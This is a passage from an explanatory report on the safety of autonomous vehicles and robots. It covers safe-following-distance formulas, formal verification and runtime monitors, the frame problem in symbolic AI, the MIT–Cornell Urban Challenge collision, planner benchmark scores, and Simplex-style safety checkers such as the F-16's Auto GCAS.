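If the result is negative, d is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough if the front car brakes harder than the rear one. After their speeds match, the front car is always slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

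Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². In the response time, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It needs another 55.125 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25 metres. The required distance is 10.25 + 55.125 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

The formula gives a safe distance for one moment. To cover a whole drive, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a "proper response". When the gap falls below d, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still too small, it must not set off. The gap can't shrink to zero without first falling to d, and the formula guarantees that braking from that point is enough to prevent a collision. After each episode, the cars are again at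 a safe distance or the rear car is stationary, so the same argument applies to the next. By induction, the rear car never hits the front one.

When several cars are nearby, the vehicle can work out the limit each one places on its acceleration and obey the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the definitions so that these limits never contradict each other. If the rules also required a front car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, a car in the middle might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

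### When a premise is false

The symbols in the formula stand for assumptions about cars and roads, and changing one can alter the result a great deal. The table shows the example above with different assumptions.

| Assumption | Required distance in metres |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 |
| Both cars on a 5 per cent downhill slope | 46.6 |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 |
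| Rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² | 95.5 |

The last row could represent worn tyres. Suppose the car's software still assumes it can brake at 4 m/s² and keeps a distance of 40.4 metres. If the car ahead brakes as hard as the model allows, the rear car hits it at about 15 m/s (53 km/h). The proof still holds, but it shows only that a car that brakes at 4 m/s² or more will stop in time, and this car cannot brake that hard.

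Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the parameters are assumptions and that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. A higher B makes the assumption safer but lengthens every required gap, and at the extreme the car must assume that any car ahead can stop instantly. They argue that regulators should choose the values, because the choice determines what a driver may reasonably expect of others.

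Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how accurately a car can determine these values. Overheated or wet brakes, cold tyres and worn tread all reduce the car's braking. Bends do too, because turning uses some of the tyres' grip. Better brakes or tyres may let the car ahead stop harder than expected. Sensors measure distance and speed with some error, and there is always a small chance of several bad readings in a row. A car that always allowed for the worst combination would leave gaps so long that few people would want to use it.

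Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into small sets of conditions, such as dry, flat roads, each with its own strict limits. Engineers can then prove safety within each set, and cars can keep shorter gaps on good roads. However, the car may still misidentify the conditions it is in. If it mistakes ice for wet tarmac, it will apply limits proved for the wrong surface.

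They also found crashes that the formula misses. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at only 4 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 seconds and no acceleration, the formula gives 21.25 metres. At that distance, the rear car's calculated stopping point is no further forward than the front car's, but the cars collide before they reach those points. After 3.5 seconds both would be travelling at 6 m/s and the rear car would be 2.25 metres too far forward, so the cars need 23.5 metres. The 2017 proof covers only cases where the front car brakes harder, but an engineer who copied the formula without that condition would get an unsafe distance. Koopman and colleagues give an extended formula that covers this case.

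### A robot that grasps space debris

In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (2022), Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues tested requirements in simulation and on hardware. Their robot arm is designed to capture a spent rocket stage by its engine nozzle. A depth camera produces a cloud of points, which the software uses to look for smooth patches on the nozzle and select the best place to grip. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), development was almost complete when the verification began.

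The team wrote 20 requirements using FRET, a NASA tool that translates restricted English into temporal logic. Two describe the whole task and 18 give the details. The team then rewrote the software's image filter and grasp selection in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved five requirements. For example, the filter never returns an empty cloud, and the software raises a flag if it finds no possible grasp.

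Runtime monitors, applied here to recorded logs, covered eight requirements, including one that the team had also proved. Three other requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. One was that the target must be motionless before contact. This was true in the tests only because nobody set the target moving, and a real mission would need some way to establish that it was still.

The requirements included pulling the target 0.3 to 0.5 metres and gripping it with a force of 180 newtons. The robot met both in simulation, but on the physical test bed the monitors reported violations. The arm's safety mode did not allow such a long pull, and 180 newtons was the gripper's maximum, which it could not always reach. The team used experiments to revise the requirements to 0.2 to 0.5 metres and 100 to 180 newtons. When the team deliberately reduced the grip to 40 newtons, the target slipped out, and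 the monitors for grip and pulling distance both reported violations.

The five proofs could not have revealed the hardware problem, because the Dafny model does not include grip force or the arm's reach. They also apply to the rewritten program rather than the robot's own Python code. To guarantee that the filter never returns an empty cloud, the team added a line to the model that returns the original points if the filter would remove them all. The guarantee applies to the robot only if its Python code does the same.

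Translating a requirement into logic can introduce an error. For example, one English requirement is that the software generate several candidate grasps, but the formal version is length(grasps) ≥ 0, which is true even if the software generates none.

### What better tools can and cannot fix

Tools have reduced state explosion more than the other limits. A model of five cars, each with 100 possible positions and 50 possible speeds, has about 3 × 10¹⁸ states, too many to check one by one. Engineers can leave out details that don't affect the requirement, or verify parts separately, as in the platooning work. Better algorithms also make it feasible to verify larger models. However, each simplification needs its own justification, because omitted parts may be important, as the missing communication procedures show.

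Tools can also deal with timing and continuous motion. The lane-change controller moves in steps and has no position between them, whereas a car moves continuously. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, modelled the RSS following rule with differential equations for the cars' motion and proved it safe with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover. Instead of visiting states, a theorem prover derives a result by logical steps. The central step is to show that the following statement always remains true:

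x_r + v_r²/2b ≤ x_f + v_f²/2B

Here x_r and x_f are the positions of the rear and front cars. In words, the rear car's stopping point never lies beyond the front car's. If this is true at the start, and every control decision and all motion preserve it, it is always true. The proof covers infinitely many speeds and distances, and every controller that obeys the rule. Strauss and Mitsch also translated specific controllers into Python by a method that preserves the guarantee. They state in their model that the front car brakes harder than the rear one, so anyone who uses the proof can see this condition.

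Tools can find only some of the errors in a specification. A program can detect that a requirement such as length(grasps) ≥ 0 is always true, or that two requirements contradict each other. It can't discover from the formulas that a gripper is too weak, or that three seconds is too long to follow another car closely. Engineers have to find such errors through validation. A proof also gives no assurance about events that the model leaves out.

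Better proofs about the planner cannot remove the assumption that perception is correct. If perception reports a car 45 metres ahead when it is at 35 metres, the gap satisfies the RSS rule in the example but is unsafe. Engineers can allow for a known limit on the error, as in the proof about the taxiing aircraft. With errors of up to 10 metres, the autonomous car must keep a measured distance of 50.4 metres. If perception misses the car ahead, there is no distance to put into the formula, and the rule never applies.

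Runtime monitors can sometimes detect that an assumption has failed. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) used them to check whether a simulated Mars rover met the assumptions of its Dafny model. Strauss and Mitsch used their proof to derive monitors that compare a car's measured motion with the model. Such a monitor could reveal worn tyres when the car slows less than it should, though perhaps only during an emergency. A monitor observes only one drive, whereas model checking covers every drive the model allows. A monitor can also check a learned driver's plans against a distance rule. But if it takes its list of objects from a perception network, it will miss any car the network misses.

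## Why do symbolic systems fail when something new happens?

A symbolic system reasons over a written description of the world, so it can fail when the description leaves something out. Researchers studied this problem decades before driverless cars reached public roads, and the causes they identified also explain vehicle failures.

### Facts that stay the same

In 1969, two founders of the logical approach to artificial intelligence tried to describe actions in formal logic. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, used a notation called the situation calculus, in which each fact holds in a particular situation and each action leads to a new situation. For a robot R that moves from room A to room B, one could write:

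in(R, A, s) → in(R, B, result(move, s))

Here, s is the situation before the move and result(move, s) is the situation after it. Suppose the robot is red in s. The rule covers only location, so it doesn't support the obvious conclusion that the robot is still red after the move. Someone has to add a statement that moving leaves the colour unchanged, and a similar statement for every other fact that moving doesn't affect.

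McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem in an example about a telephone call. To prove that one person could get into conversation with another, they had to assume that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With n actions and m facts that can change, an engineer may need n × m statements that an action leaves a fact unchanged. A household robot with 50 actions and 200 facts would need up to 10,000.

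Most planning software avoids the extra statements by following the convention that an action changes only the facts in its list of effects. This keeps descriptions short, but if the programmers forget to list an effect, the planner's record of the world becomes wrong when the effect occurs. Suppose a pair of glasses is lying on the red book that a robot has to fetch. When the robot picks up the book, the glasses move too, but the planner's record still lists them as on the table.

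### Exceptions without end

McCarthy and Hayes also noticed that the rule for making a call has exceptions. Someone may have torn the page out of the directory, the line may be down, or the other person may have got a telephone too recently to be listed. A programmer can add a condition for each exception, but someone can always think of another exception. McCarthy later named this the qualification problem.

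Driving rules have the same weakness. A car may go at a green light unless the junction is full, an ambulance is crossing, or a police officer is holding up a hand. Programmers often treat such a rule as a default, which applies unless the system has information about an exception. This works only for exceptions that the programmers have described and the sensors can detect.

A related convention, the closed-world assumption, treats every statement that the system can't derive as false. This suits a railway timetable, where if no 3.15 train is listed, no train leaves at 3.15. A planner that treats an empty list of obstacles as an empty road makes the same assumption, but a perception system's list is much less complete than a timetable. The alternative is to treat everything unlisted as unknown. A car that applied this rule strictly would hardly move, because something undetected could be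 on any stretch of road.

### A medical program outside its field

McCarthy (1984), in *SOME EXPERT SYSTEM NEED COMMON SENSE*, described how these gaps affected expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules. He called these systems "brittle" because they are difficult to extend beyond their original scope and usually don't recognise their own limits.

His main example was MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It prompted the doctor for symptoms, sites of infection and laboratory results, matched the answers against its rules and recommended antibiotics. It could also explain its reasoning. Within its field it scored better than medical students and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases working in the same way.

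If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before the course ended, because the diarrhoea also needs treatment. MYCIN could not take this into account because its rules dealt with bacteria, symptoms, tests, antibiotics and treatments, but did not represent illness or death.

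MYCIN handled an unknown bacterium more safely. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and if a user entered the new bacterium, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response". This made the failure visible, whereas the cholera case contained only words MYCIN recognized and produced a confident, dangerous answer. McCarthy expected a doctor to notice the omission and look elsewhere for the missing treatment, but a driverless vehicle has nobody to do this.

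Extending such a program takes continuous work. Some of the experts whom McCarthy consulted thought MYCIN would be fit for sale only if someone kept it up to date with new tests, theories, diagnoses and drugs. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, set out to write down everyday knowledge. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* notes that critics have often attacked it harshly for producing rather unimpressive results from huge resources. Besides facts, a machine needs a way to apply them to the problem in front of it.

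### The collision between Talos and Skynet

In the final of DARPA's Urban Challenge on 3 November 2007, eleven driverless vehicles shared a closed course on a former air base in California. About four and a half hours into the race, MIT's Talos and Cornell's Skynet collided at low speed. The damage was minor and both vehicles finished. The two teams reconstructed the collision from their logs in a joint paper, *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008).

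Skynet reached the junction first and had trouble with the turn. Its software represented the lane as a polygon with straight edges, which cut off part of the sharp bend, and concrete barriers took up much of the rest. Small variations in the laser readings repeatedly made the way ahead seem blocked. Then the tracking software produced a phantom obstacle that lasted about two seconds. Skynet started its procedure for blocked roads and reversed. Next, the procedure relaxed the planner's constraints step by step, ignoring first small obstacles and then the lane boundaries.

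Talos should have waited behind the safety car that was following Skynet. A bug had made the lane 3 metres too wide in Talos's internal map, so Talos drove past the safety car and then started to go around Skynet. MIT's software sorted everything into static and moving obstacles, without identifying which were vehicles. It counted an object as moving only above 3 metres per second, because at lower speeds sensor noise and Talos's own motion could make a wall seem to move.

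While Talos was passing, Skynet set off at about 1.5 metres per second. Talos's software still treated Skynet as a static obstacle, so it steered in front of Skynet without predicting its path. Skynet's planner ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane polygon, and Skynet's tracker registered Talos as a moving object only one second before the impact. When Talos's path closed, its planner had no feasible plan within the lane limits. Talos braked under its emergency plan but kept the steering of the last feasible path, which turned towards Skynet.

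Talos's main error was to treat anything that had not been moving as if it would stay where it was, which resembles the convention that planners use for the frame problem. MIT's programmers had also assumed that obstacles inside a junction would be things like signposts, traffic islands and trees, so the software kept no clear space in front of Skynet. This default was reasonable but had an obvious exception, because cars often stop at junctions. A stopped car was new only to Talos's software, which had no category for it.

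A richer set of categories might not have helped. Until June 2007, MIT's software was designed to recognise vehicles by their size and position. In one test, the tracker briefly lost a car and gave it a new number when it found it again. Talos then treated the car as a new arrival at the junction and went out of turn. The team adopted the simpler categories because of that failure.

The collision also had causes other than explicit planning rules. Skynet's phantom obstacle came from a hand-built statistical tracker, and the lane-widening bug was an ordinary programming mistake. Fletcher and colleagues attribute most of the other factors to hard trade-offs. Raising the speed threshold, for example, produces fewer phantom cars but misses more real cars that are moving slowly.

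### Why Alice stuttered

Caltech's vehicle, Alice, failed in the qualifying rounds of the same contest. In a test that required left turns into traffic, it stuttered in the middle of a junction and nearly caused a collision. Researchers at Caltech and the University of Illinois later traced this to an interaction between three parts of its software:

- The path planner sometimes asked for a sharp left turn from a low speed.
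- The steering controller limited how fast the wheel could turn at low speed, to protect the steering mechanism, so Alice drifted away from the planned path.
- An obstacle-avoidance component slowed the vehicle whenever it strayed too far from the path, which kept it at low speed.

Each rule made sense separately, but together they trapped the vehicle in a cycle. The planner worked only if the controller could follow any path it produced, and this condition had not been stated. The researchers built a formal model of the planner and controller and worked out how sharply a planned path could turn while still letting the vehicle stay safely close to it. The failure came from the unstated condition rather than a novel object, since nothing unusual had happened on the road. Engineers could find the fault by analysis because every part of the system was explicit.

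### How a simple planner won in 2023

Because these rule-based vehicles had such problems, many researchers expected learned planners to handle varied traffic better. The nuPlan benchmark allowed a direct comparison. It creates 15-second simulations from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The planner controls one car and is scored from 0 to 100 on safety, progress, comfort and obeying traffic rules. A collision that is the planner's fault usually reduces its score for that simulation to zero.

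Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, began with the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, a rule more than twenty years old. It sets a car's acceleration by a formula:

dv/dt = a(1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car in front, s* the safety margin, a the acceleration limit and δ a constant the engineer chooses. With a = 1 m/s², δ = 4, a target speed of 15 m/s and a safety margin of 20 metres, a car doing 10 m/s accelerates at about 0.55 m/s² when the gap is 40 metres and brakes at about 3.2 m/s² when the gap is 10 metres.

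Their planner, PDM-Closed, applies this rule at five target speeds and three sideways positions within the lane, which gives 15 candidate paths. It assumes everyone else will continue at a constant velocity, simulates each candidate, scores the results and picks the best. If even the best path leads to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard.

The rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 92 on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes, with traffic that responded to the car. PlanCNN, the best learned planner in the comparison, scored 72, and plain IDM scored 77. A hybrid version of PDM won the 2023 nuPlan competition. These results contradicted the common claim that rule-based planning generalises poorly, at least for ordinary traffic.

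However, the conditions suited the planner. The simulator gave it a detailed map and the exact position of every object, and the planner's scoring function closely resembled the benchmark's. The other simulated cars also used IDM.

### Crashes, roadworks and lane changes

PDM-Closed can't change lanes. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues took its near-perfect score on nuPlan as a sign that the benchmark was too easy. Their paper, *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), introduces interPlan, a benchmark that modifies nuPlan scenes by adding roadworks, crashed vehicles, parked cars and people who step into the road, or by giving the car a destination that requires a lane change. It has 80 scenes, ten of each type. A planner that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero for that scene.

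The table gives scores from 0 to 100. The last two columns cover only the 30 lane-change scenes and show the percentage in which the car reached its target lane and the percentage in which it avoided a collision.

| Planner | Val14 | interPlan | Roadworks | Crash site | Reached lane | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 42 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| IDM with MOBIL (rules) | 75 | 31 | 21 | 0 | 52 | 80 |
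| DTPP (learned cost function) | 73 | 25 | 18 | 18 | 33 | 93 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 25 | 13 | 0 | 40 | 43 |
| GameFormer (learned) | 75 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 87 |

PDM-Closed kept its lead but lost more than half its score, falling to 42. Even that overstates its performance. It scored 62 in each of the three groups of lane-change scenes without ever reaching the target lane, because it earned points for staying safe and comfortable in its original lane. Without those scenes, its average is about 30. At the crash sites, it stopped behind the wrecked cars and waited, because it had no rule for recognizing that two cars whose outlines overlap have crashed and won't drive on.

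The learned planners did no better overall, although DTPP passed some of the crash sites. All of them had been trained on ordinary nuPlan scenes, so the added obstacles were outside their training distribution as well as outside the rules of PDM-Closed.

The best result came from a hybrid in which a language model received a description of the scene and chose one of five manoeuvres, such as merging left or overtaking an obstacle, and PDM-Closed then planned the path. With a small model, Llama-7B, this scored 53, but the gain was unreliable. A larger version of the same model scored 48, GPT-3.5 scored 40, and the planner sometimes alternated between overtaking and waiting until it was stuck.

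### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Learned planners have since improved more on ordinary scenes than on unusual ones. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) compares several planners with a system that chooses at each step between the proposals of PDM-Closed and those of FlowDrive*, a learned planner with rule-based post-processing. The scores below come from that comparison, except for the row for the diffusion planner *ExecDiffuser* (2026). Val14 scores are for responsive traffic.

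| Planner | Type | Val14 | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | learned | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| *ExecDiffuser* | learned | 87.1 | 38.4 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| FlowDrive* | hybrid | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | hybrid | 94.2 | 54.1 |

GIGAFLOW, a closed-source learned planner, scored 93.8 on Val14, so rules no longer have a clear advantage in ordinary traffic. On interPlan, the best planners in this table combine learning with rules, but even the top one scores far lower than it does on Val14.

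*GRID-Planner* (2026) reports an interPlan score of 57.3 for its own learned planner, which would beat every hybrid above. But it also reports 52.9 for Diffusion Planner, more than twice the 24.7 that Le Large and colleagues list. The two sets of results evidently come from different test conditions, so they don't show whether a purely learned planner now leads.

Results also depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes nuPlan's Test14-hard set as the 272 scenes on which PDM did worst. Diffusion Planner beats PDM-Closed on these scenes, 76.0 to 65.1, when the other cars simply replay their recorded movements. When they respond using IDM, PDM-Closed scores higher, 75.2 to 69.2. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced these simple responses with more realistic ones and found that rule-based planners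 no longer had an advantage.

All these tests give the planner perfect perception, which real cars don't have. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) replaced only the learned planner in the driving network UniAD with each of sixteen textbook planners. These had no detailed map and relied on UniAD's own imperfect detections and forecasts. In HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images, UniAD's original planner scored 32.0 out of 100. The textbook planners scored between 26.2 and 41.8, with nine scoring higher than the original and seven lower.

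The best planner first searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles, then optimises the car's motion against the forecast positions of moving ones. It raised the average score from 26.6 to 45.4 when there was a stationary car on the road, but brought no gain against cars that steered at the vehicle. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and the textbook planner completed the route in 31 of those using the same perception. Explicit planning is therefore still useful when perception is noisy, but the design of the rules matters a great deal. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored higher still at 44.9.

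### Can anyone write down how to change lanes?

Chris Urmson, who heads Aurora and led the technical work on the car that won the 2007 Urban Challenge, argues that a purely logical approach to driving is bound to fail. His example in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024) is a freeway lane change. The car can clearly move over if the next lane is empty, and clearly can't if a vehicle is alongside. In less clear cases, it must judge whether to take a gap that would intrude on another driver's space, whether a driver who slows slightly is making room, and how much more assertive to be when its exit is close. He thinks no simple set of requirements gives the right answer in these cases.

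Part of this decision can in fact be written down. MOBIL, the lane-change rule in the interPlan test, compares the accelerations that IDM predicts with and without the change. The car changes lane if

gain for the car + p · (total gain for the cars behind) > threshold

provided that no car behind would have to brake too hard. The number p sets how considerate the car is. Suppose changing lane gains the car 0.8 m/s², costs the new follower 1.2 and gains the old follower 0.2, and the threshold is 0.1. With p = 0.5, the total is 0.3 and the car changes lane. With p = 1, it is −0.2 and the car stays. An engineer could lower p as the exit approaches. Urmson's objection is therefore weaker against planners that weigh costs than against strict yes-or-no logic.

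In the interPlan scenes, the car with this rule reached its target lane more often than any learned planner did. With only 30 scenes, though, its lead over PDM-Open could easily be chance. The car also collided in a fifth of the scenes. Some collisions happened because the rule wrongly predicted that a vehicle approaching from behind would brake. This supports the most specific part of Urmson's argument, that the difficulty lies in judging what another driver is about to do.

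The test can't show whether learning solves that difficulty. The simulated drivers either brake as soon as the car enters their lane or react only after it has fully merged. None of them slows down beforehand to offer a gap, so a planner that had learned to read such signals would have no advantage in this test. Urmson, whose company sells a learned system, gives no measurements of his own.

He still accepts some rules. Aurora encodes the hard rules of the road, such as stopping at a red light, as "invariants" and learns the rest from expert drivers. This division works best for rules with few exceptions. The qualification problem returns when an exception does arise, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

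### Noticing that the model is wrong

Advocates of symbolic systems have a good reply to the charge of brittleness. A system with an explicit model can predict what should happen next, compare the prediction with the result, and revise the model when they differ. In 2019, DARPA started the SAIL-ON programme to develop agents that detect and adapt to novelty in this way, mostly in games and simulations.

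HYDRA, an agent developed at the research company PARC, repairs its model when the model's predictions are wrong. Suppose its model of a game sets gravity at 9.8 m/s², so an object should fall 4.9 metres in the first second, but it falls 6 metres. HYDRA measures the mismatch and tries small changes to the model. With gravity at 10.8, the model predicts a fall of 5.4 metres, at 11.8 it predicts 5.9, and at 12.8 it predicts 6.4. HYDRA adopts 11.8, the closest match, and plans with it. Its developers tested it on balancing a pole on a cart, a version of Angry Birds and a task in Minecraft. In the pole task, they reported that it adapted very quickly to a class of changes and that people could read from the repaired model what had changed.

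Researchers at Tufts University built RAPid-Learn, an agent that combines planning with trial and error. When a step of its plan fails, it practises until it finds a sequence of movements that achieves the step's purpose, then continues with the plan. In a grid world based on Minecraft, it needed less practice than learning agents that adapted their earlier training.

These novelties were simple changes, typically to gravity, the length of the pole or the tool needed to cut down a tree, while the rest of the world stayed the same. HYDRA's developers had to list in advance which quantities the agent could adjust. If a side wind started to blow and the model had no term for wind, the agent could not correct its prediction by adjusting gravity. The agents could also fail and try again without serious consequences, which a car approaching a crash site cannot do.

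To detect a problem, a system also needs a relevant prediction to check. MYCIN did not predict whether the patient would survive the first week, so even a version that compared predictions with results would not have detected the error in its advice on cholera until someone added such a prediction.

Skynet was designed to expect a passable lane. When that expectation failed, its procedure for blocked roads removed small obstacles, and then lane boundaries, from the planning problem. But the lane was clear and only appeared blocked because of sensor errors, which the procedure could not reliably distinguish from a real change in the road.

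## Can a separate checker make a learned driver safe?

Nobody can yet prove that a large driving network is safe, and hand-written planners fail when their model leaves something out. Many developers therefore let trained networks drive but allow a simpler component to overrule them, an approach called runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. According to Crenshaw (2008), the aim is to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

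### One check, step by step

A Simplex system has a complex controller, a runtime monitor and a fallback controller. In a car, the complex controller could be a trained network and the fallback could be full braking. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and its brakes can reliably slow it at 6 m/s². Ten times a second, it runs this cycle:

1. The network proposes a command, such as accelerating at 2 m/s².
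2. The monitor calculates the car's position and speed after a tenth of a second of that command.
3. The monitor checks whether full braking from there would still stop the car short of the obstacle.
4. If it would, the car carries out the command. If not, the fallback takes over and the car brakes.

If the obstacle is 20.5 metres away, accelerating for a tenth of a second leaves the car 19.0 metres from it at 15.2 m/s. The car would then need 19.3 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects the command. Braking immediately stops the car in 18.75 metres, 1.75 metres short of the obstacle. The monitor would have accepted a command to hold speed, because the car would then have been 19.0 metres away and needed only 18.75 metres to stop.

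The monitor uses only the network's output, so the network's size doesn't affect the proof. In their tutorial on the method, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that engineers also don't have to repeat the proof when they change the main controller. They add that engineers still need some confidence in that controller, even with a monitor.

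### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. No controller can save the car, even though it hasn't crashed yet.

For the braking car, the safety margin is

h = d − v²/2b

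where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the braking rate. The car is in the recoverable set when h is zero or more. At 60 metres from the obstacle h is 41.25 metres, and at 20.5 metres it is 1.75. The monitor approves only commands that keep the car in the set, and full braking also keeps it there. If the car starts in the set, it therefore never hits the obstacle, whatever the network proposes.

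Most machines are too complicated for a one-line formula. Their monitors can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre at every step and check that it avoids all hazards and ends in a state the machine can stay in, such as parked or, for an aircraft, circling at a safe height. This handles changing surroundings better, but the prediction becomes less accurate the longer the manoeuvre lasts. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers also have to design a new switching rule for each use.

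The fallback doesn't always need a proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof with checks during operation. In designs of this kind, the system stores the last fallback plan that passed its check and follows it if neither controller produces a safe new plan. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues proved that the architecture prevents collisions even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

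However, a stored plan stays safe only while others move as predicted, as Talos's last feasible path showed in the Urban Challenge collision.

Engineers must also decide when the network gets control back. In the traditional design it never does, according to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019). Their paper, *Neural Simplex Architecture*, presents a version that can return control to the network and retrain it during operation. If control returns as soon as the danger passes, the car may alternate between accelerating and braking hard. Hobbs and colleagues say a common remedy is to keep the fallback in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a minimum time or a person's approval.

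### Shields and control barrier functions

Full braking is a crude response to a command that is only slightly unsafe. A shield instead blocks or alters unsafe commands and leaves the network in control. For the lane-change controller with the modes keep, signal and change, a shield would remove "change" from the options whenever the gap is blocked. For a numerical command, a shield can choose the nearest safe value. With the obstacle 20.5 metres away, it would reduce the network's command of 2 m/s² to about 0.98 m/s², the highest acceleration that passes the check.

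This shield still postpones all the braking to the last moment. A control barrier function spreads it out by limiting how fast the safety margin may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a constant that the engineer chooses. If u is the car's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − vu/b, and the condition becomes

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

At each step, the computer picks the acceleration closest to the network's proposal that satisfies this condition. The table shows the limits at 15 m/s with α set to 1 per second. Negative values mean braking.

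| Distance to obstacle (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 41.25 | 10.5 |
| 30 | 11.25 | −1.5 |
| 20.5 | 1.75 | −5.3 |
| 18.75 | 0 | −6.0 |

At 60 metres the limit has no practical effect, because few cars can accelerate at 10.5 m/s². At 30 metres the car has to brake gently, and the required braking never exceeds the 6 m/s² that the brakes can deliver. The filter gives a smoother ride than a switch but intervenes earlier. The step-by-step monitor would still have let the car accelerate at 30 metres. Raising α delays the braking and makes it harsher.

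Hobbs and colleagues list lane keeping, walking robots and robot arms among the applications of such filters. The filters need more computation than a switch and, like a switch, need a formula or simulation for the recoverable set.

### What happened when fighter jets got a checker

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As the instructor shouted a third radio command to recover, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

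Auto GCAS applies the recoverable-set check to a human pilot. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take in one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to level wings followed by a 5 g pull-up. When that path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain in its stored elevation data, it carries out the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, probably an earlier count. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Both organisations helped to develop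 the system, but a saved aircraft and pilot are easier to verify than most safety claims.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system doesn't intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt it or switch it off. In a 1995 study of when an intervention would annoy pilots, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain. In later interviews, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

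Avoiding the ground suits a checker unusually well because the ground doesn't move, a map shows where it is, and climbing is nearly always safe. A car has to avoid moving obstacles that mostly aren't on a map, and braking can itself cause a crash. The saves also involved human pilots rather than trained networks. Learned controllers have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, but with safety pilots on board who could take over.

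### How often a good checker stops the car for nothing

If a monitor checks ten plans a second and one check in a million is a false alarm, it intervenes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have about 360 false alarms a day. Many would come in bursts, so there would be fewer separate incidents.

Engineers can reduce braking on false alarms by requiring three alarms in a row before the car brakes. This delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 metres. In the example above, the car had only 1.75 metres to spare, so it would need a larger buffer, which would cause more alarms.

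Hobbs and colleagues observe that the right balance depends on how serious each error is. A lift door should reopen at the slightest sign of a person, because a false alarm wastes only a few seconds. Unnecessary manoeuvres are much more serious for a fighter jet. The balance is hardest to strike for a car on a busy freeway, because missing an obstacle can kill and so can braking hard in front of a lorry.

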